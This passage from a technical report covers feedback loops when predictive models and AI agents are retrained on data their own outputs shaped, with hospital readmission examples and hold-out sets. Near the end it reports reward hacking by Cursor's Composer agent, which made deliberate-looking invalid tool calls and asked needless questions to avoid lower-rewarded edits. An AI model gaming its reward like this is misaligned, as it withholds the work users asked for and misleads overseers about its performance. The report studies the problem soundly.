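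The second assumption fails easily. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 50 of them live alone, which the nurse knows and the data do not show. Without help, 40% of those living alone would return and 10% of the others. The nurse gives places to all 50 who live alone. The analyst sees the other 50 patients, of whom five return, and counts each of the 50 twice to represent all 100. This gives an estimated return rate without help of 10%, but the true rate is 25%, and more data of the same kind would not improve the estimate. The correction fails because the nurse acts on knowledge that is missing from the data, which is also what makes a nurse's overrides valuable. Without the assumption, an analyst may be able to give only a range, which can be as wide as it was for the bail judges in the previous section.

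A lottery avoids this problem but may be unacceptable. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that exploration with people risks harming them, burdening them or driving them away. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would reject a randomised model because it might treat two similar patients differently. A hospital short of places could hold a lottery among patients with nearly the same scores. This would be easier to defend, but it would reveal little about the patients at highest risk.

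Expert agreement can help where outcomes are never available. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed a method for records in which only one expert judged each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then measure how much each prediction depends on any one expert's past decisions. If the model is confident and its prediction doesn't depend on just a few experts, they infer that the experts agree and use the predicted decision as the label. Otherwise they use the observed outcome. At a child-maltreatment hotline, the recorded outcome was whether the child was removed from home. This did not capture the risk in some cases that screeners treated as high-risk, and the method improved precision for those cases.

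The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may share a mistake or a prejudice. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the idea, the added labels made little or no difference on cases with known outcomes but could make a large difference on cases without them. Nurses who over-rely on the same flag will also agree with one another, so the hospital should use decisions that nurses made before the flags existed or without seeing them.

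Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for patients whose neurological recovery doctors could not observe because of treatment decisions. It evaluates models separately on these patients and on those with known outcomes, so that expert estimates are not mistaken for observations.

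### What giving feedback does to users

Asking nurses to correct the model takes up their time and may change how they see it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 online workers review 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces, and judge whether each result was right. In half of the experimental conditions, participants also had to correct the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, although all the results were fixed in advance. Depending on the condition, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

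People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whichever of these patterns they saw. The researchers suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable. But the people who made corrections were also the only ones who believed the system was learning, so either the correcting or that belief could have caused the effect.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was learning. They combined some of the original data with data from new participants, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the system changed over time, but the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically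 significant. The abstract nevertheless reports that feedback lowered both. The follow-up therefore weakens the 2020 finding more than the abstract suggests.

Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used software that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that mattered most. Neither correcting the classification nor rewriting the list of words affected trust in the software or participants' estimates of its accuracy. All groups thought the software was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the image experiment, people had thought a system with constant accuracy was getting worse. The researchers attribute the difference to subjectivity, because people can reasonably disagree about which words matter but not about where a face is. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and no experiment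 varied subjectivity alone.

Earlier research cited in the 2026 paper suggests that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. But users who see no result from their feedback can become more frustrated than if nobody had asked for it. A hospital that retrains its model once a year should expect this frustration, and could reduce it by telling nurses what it did with their corrections.

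Lower trust is not necessarily harmful. A nurse who accepts nearly every flag might benefit from remembering the model's mistakes. These experiments measured people's opinions of a system, not whether they followed its wrong recommendations. The customisation bias described earlier could also raise trust.

### Storing feedback without retraining

Retraining changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. An operator can instead keep the weights fixed and store lessons from feedback in a memory that the system searches when it needs them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job* with agents that handled requests from simulated bank customers. They work at The Memory Company and were testing their own memory system.

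The agents attempted each of 97 tasks four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. In one version, the agent learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a short rule about what to do or avoid in such a situation, which it could look up in later attempts.

| Average success rate | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
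|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, with success or failure only | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Memory, with corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

The gains appeared only after the first attempt, as expected if the memory caused them. With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. It also solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without a memory, compared with five when it was told only whether it had succeeded. However, after solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections, compared with 88% with only success-or-failure feedback.

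The stored rules also worked for a different model. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, more than with its own. An operator that often replaces its model could therefore keep the rules collected by the old one.

The tests favoured the agents, which met the same tasks repeatedly and always received correct feedback. The researchers also ran each condition only once. The results show that agents can learn to handle recurring situations, but not that they can handle unfamiliar ones or mistaken feedback. If a hospital's agent learned from which recommendations were accepted, it could turn the nurse's 110 mistaken approvals into rules.

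A memory may also not be enough by itself. In Coco, the memory supplied background about the user, but to change when the assistant offered help, Shao and colleagues rewrote its instructions or trained a small addition to its weights. Rewriting the instructions worked better with two of the three models they tested, and training worked better with the third.

The hospital's risk model could not use such a memory directly, because its input is columns of data, not written notes. The notes could go to the agent that rebuilds the model, or the nurse could see them beside the flag. They would be easier to correct than a retrained model. If a note contains a wrong instruction to ignore patients moving into residential care, the analyst can delete the note the same day, whereas removing the effect of wrong labels usually means finding them and retraining the model.

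## Retraining on outcomes that the model's own advice has changed

Readmission records can bias a retrained model, even though they record facts and so look like safer training data than nurses' clicks. The hospital's support programme is meant to prevent readmissions. When it works, fewer flagged patients return, and a model trained on the new records will underestimate how much those patients need the programme.

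### What happens when the hospital retrains

Suppose the nurses enrol all 250 patients whom the model flags in a month, and their help cuts the number who return from 150 to 75. The model is as good as before, but its precision, the share of flagged patients who return, seems to have dropped from 60% to 30%. Its recall also seems to have dropped, from 75% to 60%, because only 75 of the 125 patients who now return were flagged.

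The analyst decides that the model is out of date and retrains it on the new records, which don't show who was in the programme. For simplicity, this example assumes that all the flagged patients have the same risk. The second model puts that risk at 30%, which is right for patients in the programme but half the true figure for patients outside it. If the hospital offers places only to patients rated at 40% or more, the flagged patients lose theirs. Then 150 of them are readmitted, and total readmissions go back to 200 a month, the same as without a model.

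The records now show a 60% risk again, so the next model restores the flags and the one after that removes them.

| Model | Rating of the 250 patients | Places they get | Number who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 250 | 75 |
| Second | 30% | 0 | 150 |
| Third | 60% | 250 | 75 |
| Fourth | 30% | 0 | 150 |

The failure depends on how closely the nurses follow the model. If they enrol a share *a* of the flagged patients, chosen at random, the recorded risk is 0.6 − 0.3*a*. The retrained model therefore still flags such patients if nurses enrol 60% of them, which gives a rating of 42%, but stops flagging them if nurses enrol 80%, which gives 36%. The change occurs at an enrolment share of two thirds, so retraining does the most harm on wards that use the model most.

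A hospital that always gave places to the 250 highest-scoring patients would be safer, because 30% is still well above the 6.7% average among unflagged patients. But a type of patient with an untreated risk of 35% would now rank above a type with an untreated risk of 60%.

Scores can also drift down without any retraining. One of the hospital's columns is the number of visits in the past year, so a patient whom the programme keeps well has fewer visits and gets a lower score at the next discharge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, calls this a feature feedback loop.

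### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an earlier debate among economists about such predictions. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. The hospital's 40% threshold creates such a jump. Any rating of 40% or more leads to an observed risk of 30%, and any lower rating leads to 60%, so no rating comes true.

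Suppose instead that the nurses enrol a share of the group equal to its rating. At a rating of 60%, they enrol 60% of the patients, and the records show a risk of 42%. The next rounds of retraining give 47.4%, 45.8% and 46.3%, and the rating settles at about 46.2%. At that point, the share of the group that the hospital enrols equals the share of the whole group that returns.

Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They distinguished stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data that appear once people use it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error after deployment of any candidate, with each candidate measured on the data that would appear if people used it.

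They also proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how strongly training responds to changes in the data, and γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model's settings move away from their best values. Each round reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. In the smooth version of the hospital example, with squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.3, so the gap falls from 13.8 percentage points to 4.2 and then to 1.2, changing sign each time. The guarantee does not hold if the model's influence is too strong or the error function has the wrong shape.

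A stable model can still serve patients badly. At a rating of 46.2%, about 115 of the 250 patients return, compared with 75 if everyone got a place. The problem would not show up in the records, because the predictions match what happens. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. The score for a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated might settle at 30%, which prompts milder treatment than the patient needs.

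An optimal model has the lowest prediction error, which is also not the same as giving patients the best result. In the example of the hospital with the 40% threshold, a rating of 60% gets everyone a place in the programme, 30% return, and the expected squared error is 0.30. A rating of 30% gets nobody a place, 60% return, and the error is 0.33. The lowest error, 0.22, comes from a rating of exactly 40%, although 30% of patients return with the programme and 60% without it. That rating is the closest to 30% that still gets them a place.

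A model can reduce its error by fitting the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing the world towards something easier to predict, which they call steering. Here steering happens to help the patients. But when doctors withdraw treatment from people with a poor prognosis, a prediction of death makes death more likely, so a model could reduce its error while more people die.

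### When the model has a strong influence

The convergence result covers models with a limited influence on the data, and a video service that promotes whatever it expects people to watch may have too much influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still work if part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. For a video, the stable signal might be quality.

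In the simplest case, a video's average watch time is *s* + *βf*, where *s* is the stable signal, *f* is the predicted watch time and *β* is how strongly the prediction influences watch time. (This *β* is unrelated to the one above.) The operator retrains with a penalty δ on large predictions, a technique called regularisation. Each new prediction is then (*s* + *βf*) ÷ (1 + δ), and the predictions converge whenever the size of *β* is less than 1 + δ. The operator can therefore make the predictions converge for any positive *β* by choosing a large enough penalty.

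Suppose a video would get ten minutes of viewing on its own, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5 by making the video more prominent. Without a penalty, the predictions rise from 10 to 25 to 47.5 minutes and keep growing. With δ = 3, they rise from 2.5 to 3.4 to 3.8 and settle at 4. The predictions for a video that would get five minutes on its own settle at 2. Both final predictions are too low, but the first is still twice the second, which is the correct ratio.

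This works because promotion affects both videos equally. Hardt also analyses influence that varies from item to item, and his formula shows that the ranking can then be wrong. A video worth ten minutes that gains nothing from promotion settles at 2.5, while one worth eight minutes that gains 1.5 per predicted minute settles at 3.2. Retraining would therefore rank the second video higher, even though the first is worth more.

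Hardt also shows how to recover the stable signal from three successive models without withholding anything from anyone. The smooth hospital example gave ratings of 60%, 42% and 47.4%. The first change was −18 points and the second was +5.4, so the influence is 5.4 ÷ −18 = −0.3. Adding back its effect gives 42% + 0.3 × 60% = 60%, which is the untreated risk. In practice, a month's 250 patients would be too few, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two such rates by four or five points. The method also fails if patients or treatments change between versions, which is the usual reason for retraining.

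### A harmful model that looks accurate

The hospital's predictions are self-defeating, because acting on a high score prevents the readmission. Other predictions are self-fulfilling, as in Fybish and Susnjak's example of a bank that makes default more likely by charging a risky borrower more interest. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice because the outcomes seem to confirm them.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the wrong patients.

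To illustrate what monitoring would find, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 patients survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, moves in opposite directions at the cancer centre and the hospital.

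| | AUC before | AUC after | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre, which stops treating fast-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths within six months |
| Hospital, which enrols every flagged patient | 0.81 | 0.70 | 75 fewer readmissions a month |

The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one and now treat only one group. Only one group's care changes, so the AUC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens. The gap can widen because the group with better prospects improves or because the other group gets worse. In the cancer example, the patients with poor prospects lose a treatment that helped them, so the rise in AUC is a sign of harm. A high AUC in the original validation study does not rule out this harm.

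Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examined calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients it gives a 60% risk have the outcome. They proved that if a model is calibrated before and after people start using it to make decisions, using it has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. If 60% of the hospital's flagged patients were still returning after a year, the nurses would be ignoring the flags or the programme would not be working.

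These results do not cover models with many features or hospitals where doctors already treated only some patients. But they do show that an operator should not treat a stable AUC as evidence of safety, or a falling AUC as a reason to retrain. The operator also has to monitor who gets treatment and what happens to them.

### Simulated loops

The strength of a loop depends on how often people act on predictions, so simulations often include that rate as a parameter. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) started from real patient records and a published model. Whenever the model predicted a bad outcome for an untreated patient, a simulated clinician treated the patient with one set probability, and the treatment worked with a second set probability. As both probabilities approached 100%, the model's measured performance dropped sharply,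 although its predictions had not changed, because treatment prevented the outcomes it had predicted. An operator who trusted the measurements might have replaced or abandoned a model that was helping patients.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) added retraining in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*. They varied usage, which is the share of cases in which a prediction influenced the recorded outcome, and adherence, which measures how closely the outcome followed that prediction. Despite the name, a lower adherence value means the outcome followed the prediction more closely.

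| Usage | Adherence value | Gap between predictions and recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 (followed exactly) | Shrank towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stayed about the same |
| 100% | 3 (followed loosely) | Kept growing |

When users followed every prediction exactly, the model seemed to become perfect because it was retrained on its own earlier predictions. When they followed every prediction loosely, each round added more noise than the last. Most combinations of settings led to one of these extremes. The simulation used regression models on two artificial data sets, and users' influence completely replaced the outcome that would otherwise have occurred. Users have less control over real outcomes, as when a nurse's decision changes a patient's risk of readmission but does not determine it.

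Mistakes can still build up, as they did in the previous section's intensive-care simulation. Veprikov and colleagues cite later work in which Adam and colleagues call this error amplification.

### House prices and Scottish hospital admissions

The property site Zillow publishes estimates of what homes are worth and retrains its model on recent sales. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) used updates to Zillow's algorithm to measure how much the estimates affect sale prices. It found an average reliance of 15%, meaning that an estimate $10,000 higher raises the expected sale price by $1,500. It also found that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes go up by $2,000 or more.

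On these figures, a single mistake fades quickly. A $10,000 overestimate adds $1,500 to one home's sale price, then roughly $300 to the estimate for each similar home, and then $45 to each of those homes' sale prices. Malik and Manzoor are more worried about the stated confidence, which Zillow shows as a price range. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and the estimate is $440,000. If buyers and sellers ignored the estimate, the sale would reveal a $40,000 error. With 15% reliance, the home sells for $406,000 and the error appears to be $34,000. The model then looks more accurate than it is, the range narrows, and people rely on the estimate more.

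In Malik and Manzoor's mathematical model, the feedback loop continues until people follow the estimates completely and prices are unrelated to what buyers want. The real market is far from that point. When Zillow changed its algorithm in June 2021, its average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, but the displayed range widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. Malik and Manzoor suggest that Zillow was correcting earlier overconfidence, though they accept that this doesn't confirm their model. They measured both links in the loop but did not observe the loop itself.

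Scotland's SPARRA score is closer to the hospital example. It estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors can see it and offer extra care. The third version came into use in 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe the fourth in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They trained it on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores. If doctors had protected people with a certain risk factor, the new model would underestimate how dangerous that factor is.

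The researchers could not measure how much this happened because they had no recent records from Scotland without the score in use. The same problem affects their comparison of the two versions. The 50,000 people rated highest by the new version had about 4,000 more admissions than the 50,000 rated highest by the old one. Some of that difference could be because doctors, acting on the old version's scores, kept some of the people it rated highest out of hospital.

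They propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher, which slightly reduces accuracy. In the invented hospital, doctors would see the old model's 60% instead of the new model's 30%, and the patients would keep their places. This is easy to implement and prevents the most dangerous error, but it corrects only scores that are too low. A patient whose untreated risk really has fallen keeps the old high score, and the hospital must keep running the old model.

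The SPARRA work also suggests that retraining may not always be necessary. Liley and colleagues trained a test model on data up to May 2014 and used it to score people at five dates up to May 2017, and its performance did not significantly decline. An operator whose model is this stable can avoid the retraining loop by not retraining, though over a longer period the patients and treatments may change too much for the model to stay reliable.

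### Recording treatments and correcting for them

If the hospital does retrain, it should at least record who was in the programme. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers took a similar precaution with machine translation, watermarking the system's output because they worried that later versions would train on it.

Responses to a score are harder to record when they can take many forms. A family doctor who sees a high SPARRA score might phone the patient, change a prescription or do nothing different. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that most British healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record such responses, and that nobody can say exactly how far a score influenced a decision. The hospital's task is easier because its programme has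 a list of members.

With that list, the analyst might add enrolment as a column in the data, but this can produce badly wrong estimates. In the previous section's example of 100 patients with identical records, the nurse enrolled the 50 who lived alone. The programme halves their risk from 40% to 20%, but that is still twice the 10% risk of the others. A model with an enrolment column would therefore estimate that the programme doubles the risk of readmission.

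A causal correction uses a separate estimate of the treatment's effect. Ansari and colleagues give formulas for recovering a model's true performance from this estimate and the observed results. In the hospital, the programme lowers enrolled patients' readmission risk by 30 percentage points and a quarter of all patients are enrolled, so the model has lowered the overall readmission rate by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

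True precision = observed precision + reduction ÷ share flagged = 0.30 + 0.075 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60

True recall = 1 − share of patients who were unflagged and returned ÷ (observed readmission rate + reduction) = 1 − 0.05 ÷ (0.125 + 0.075) = 0.75

Both match the figures from before the programme. In simulations, the corrected results stayed close to the true values. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected precision was off by about 65% and the uncorrected recall by about 40%.

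The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Suppose the programme loses staff and prevents only a quarter of readmissions, but the analyst still assumes that it prevents half. About 45% of the enrolled patients would return, and the analyst would double this to get an untreated risk of 90%, when the true risk is 60%. A randomised trial would give the most reliable estimate of the programme's effect. Without one, the analyst must assume that the records contain everything that affects both enrolment and readmission, and the patients who live alone show how easily this assumption fails. The formulas also assume that each patient gets one prediction and that the model influences care only through its flags.

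Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend changing what the model predicts, so that it estimates a patient's outcome under each available treatment, or the difference that treatment would make. The hospital could use such a model to identify the patients the programme would help most. Building it requires the same kind of evidence as the correction, with enough detail to show how the effect varies between patients.

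### Keeping older data

The hospital can delay the failure by training on both new records and those from before the programme, which show the untreated risk. With equal amounts of each, the flagged patients' rating would be 45%, above the threshold. With twice as many new records as old ones, it would be exactly 40%. A hospital with one year of old records and full enrolment could retrain for two years before these patients lost their places in the programme. Over that time, the old records would represent current patients less well.

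Taori and Hashimoto show that the long-term result depends on a continuing supply of data that the model has not influenced. In their setting, each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* examples labelled by the current model to all the data collected so far. If a single round adds a bias of at most δ, the total bias never exceeds δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*. With equal numbers of human and model labels, this limit is 2δ. If only one label in ten comes from people, it is 10δ.

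Their model supplies wrong labels but does not change the outcomes themselves, so the formula does not apply directly to readmissions. The equivalent of fresh human labels would be new patients whose care the readmission model had not affected.

### Withholding scores from a random group

The hospital can create such patients by hiding the model's output for a random group, known as a hold-out set. For these patients, the screen has to show that a score is hidden. The analyst then trains the next model on this group alone.

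Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that the patients whom nurses choose not to enrol are no substitute, because the nurses may have had reasons that are not in the records.

If the hospital hides the flags of 25 of the 250 patients and none of the 25 gets a place, as in the earlier lottery, about 15 will return. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the estimated risk, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25), or about 10 percentage points, so the plausible range for the group's risk is about 41% to 79%. This is precise enough for the decision at hand, because chance would push the estimate below the 40% threshold only about once in 75 months. But 25 patients are too few to train a model that separates patients by age and diagnosis. Halving the standard error takes four times as many patients, and each patient without a place adds 0.3 readmissions on average.

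Nurses can still enrol a patient whose flag is hidden. If they enrolled half of the 25 on their own judgement, there would be about four extra readmissions instead of seven or eight, and the observed risk would be 45%. That is the risk under ordinary care without the model, which is what Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want a score to estimate. This risk could change as nurses learn to recognise, unaided, the patients the model tends to flag.

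Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also work out how large the hold-out set should be. A larger one leaves more patients without a score but makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. The total cost is

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*),

where *N* is the number of patients, *n* the number held out, *k*₁ the cost per patient of having no score, and *k*₂(*n*) the cost per patient of the errors in a model trained on *n* people.

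The hospital discharges 12,000 patients a year, and without a model it has 0.075 extra readmissions per patient. Suppose a model trained on 200 patients would be no better than none, and that the extra readmissions per patient caused by model errors halve whenever the training set doubles. Then *k*₂(*n*) is 15 ÷ *n*, and holding out about 1,550 patients, or 13%, minimizes the total at about 217 extra readmissions a year, 116 of them in the hold-out set. If the hospital instead retrained each year on all the new records, the flags would disappear every second year, leading to 900 extra readmissions in each of those years, or an average of 450 a year.

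The advantage is greater for large populations. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the loss from using hold-out sets can grow as slowly as *N* to the power of two thirds, where *N* is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means roughly four times the loss. The loss from never updating, or from updating on everybody, grows at least in proportion to *N*. The proof assumes that risks keep changing, that a score's usefulness depends directly on its accuracy, and that the loss from going without a score is limited. The ethical objection starts with the last of these assumptions.

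### The ethical objection

A doctor should use whatever would help the patient in front of them, but a hold-out set deliberately withholds the model's advice from some patients. Researchers can usually justify withholding a new treatment in a clinical trial because nobody yet knows whether it works. Chislett and colleagues point out that this justification does not apply to a hold-out set, because an operator keeps a model only if it expects the model to help. Ansari and colleagues add that once the model has become part of standard care, the objection to withholding it grows stronger. But retraining without a hold-out set can harm many more patients, though less visibly, because nobody chose which patients would be harmed.

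Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out set is justified depends on what the model predicts. They find one easier to defend for SPARRA, where the admission may be months away and the score is a small part of what a doctor considers. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a patient could die within hours if an alert is hidden, and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. The models that are most dangerous to withhold often also do the most damage when they are wrong.

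A hospital could ask discharge patients for consent to hide their flags, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. If the volunteers were healthier or had more help at home, the next model would underestimate the risk of the patients who refused. Hiding flags on whole wards chosen at random avoids treating neighbouring patients differently and keeps nurses who see flags away from patients whose flags are hidden, but a patient's care then depends on which ward had a bed.

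In the invented hospital, a hold-out set of 25 flagged patients a month would cause up to 90 extra readmissions a year. That is hard to justify while the hospital can estimate the programme's effect well in another way, such as from a trial elsewhere. The hospital could then use a smaller or occasional hold-out set to check the correction.

Withholding a model is least objectionable before everybody has it. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales in which family doctors received a model for predicting emergency admissions. The model was introduced in stages, in random order, and the doctors still waiting for it provided the comparison. A hospital could do the same with its wards. Nobody would lose a tool they already had, but the comparison would end when the last ward received the model, and later versions would need another source of outcomes unaffected by the model's advice.

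## Training continuously on what users do

The hospital in the example retrains on records that are at least a month old. Some software companies use much newer data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its code-suggestion model on what programmers did with the suggestions an hour or two earlier.

Training a language model continuously on what users do is unusual. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the dominant practice as offline, meaning developers train a model on people's annotations or on simulated tasks, then discard what happens when people use it. One obstacle is that live use rarely produces a number to train on. A user is more likely to write "that broke the login page" than to give a score out of ten.

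Reinforcement learning needs such a number, called a reward. The training software gives each of the model's outputs a reward and adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. With live users, the cycle has six steps.

1. Serve. The operator gives users the current version of the model.
2. Observe. The software logs what each user does next, such as accepting a suggestion, deleting it or complaining.
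3. Score. A rule or a second model turns that behaviour into a reward.
4. Update. The training software adjusts the model's weights.
5. Test. The operator runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks and holds it back if it does much worse.
6. Release. The new version replaces the old one and starts producing the data for the next round.

A model trained continuously on what users do learns only from how they responded to the output they saw, whereas the hospital's records contain an outcome to predict. The published cases are coding assistants and chatbots, not predictive models built with AutoML, but an AutoML product that deploys and updates models could train on its users' responses in the same way.

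### A reward for accepted code

Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that it is sometimes best to suggest nothing, because bad suggestions distract programmers and their next edit can't always be predicted. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to filter suggestions. The filter scored each situation from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make no suggestion when a good one was unlikely.

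In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at 10%. An operator can set any other threshold *t* by using a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

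The model doesn't need to be given *p*, because it learns by trial. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, in which the model acts partly at random, so it shows a doubtful suggestion only some of the time. If it shows the suggestion with probability *q*, the average reward is *q*(*p* − 0.25), which rises with *q* when *p* is above 25% and falls with *q* when *p* is below it. Each acceptance makes similar output more likely, and each rejection makes it less likely, in proportion to the reward. When *p* is exactly 25%, there are on average three rejections at −0.25 for each acceptance at 0.75, so their effects cancel out.

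This calculation is valid only for the version of the model that produced the suggestions. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect new data before it can take the next step. In the system Jackson and colleagues describe, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Given the same number of requests, programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30, and reject 49 instead of 70. That is an improvement for anyone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better.

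Acceptance is a weak label of whether a recommendation is right. The hospital's nurse accepted 73% of the model's wrong recommendations. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a wrong recommendation to this nurse would earn 0.48 on average and a right one 0.69. Training would therefore favour right recommendations over wrong ones, but also wrong recommendations over no recommendation.

### A coding agent updated every five hours

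Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The rewards are noisy, so each step needs a lot of data.

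In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Cursor published no uncertainty ranges. Both measures also concern the kind of behaviour that Cursor rewards in training, so a test based on them could miss the same faults that the training misses.

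Cursor found two cases of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without producing what the reward was meant to measure. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Training never discouraged invalid calls, because Cursor had discarded those examples, so invalid calls replaced attempts that would probably have failed. Jackson and colleagues describe the agent as making invalid calls deliberately, but these rewards produce the same behaviour without any intention. They fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures, but do not say how they found it.

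In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so a bad edit lowered the reward but a question to the user did not. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave the agent no incentive to stop asking and write the code. The agent asked more and more needless questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor was monitoring that share, so it noticed the fall and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

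Long tasks create another difficulty, because one mistaken tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor used written feedback on the faulty step. The training software inserts a hint at that step, such as a list of available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that step alone.

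### Learning from complaints and from hearts

Users of coding assistants complain much more than they praise. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a language model to label 535,737 exchanges with coding agents. Excluding initial requests, 76.6% of users' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users who got what they wanted usually moved on to the next request.

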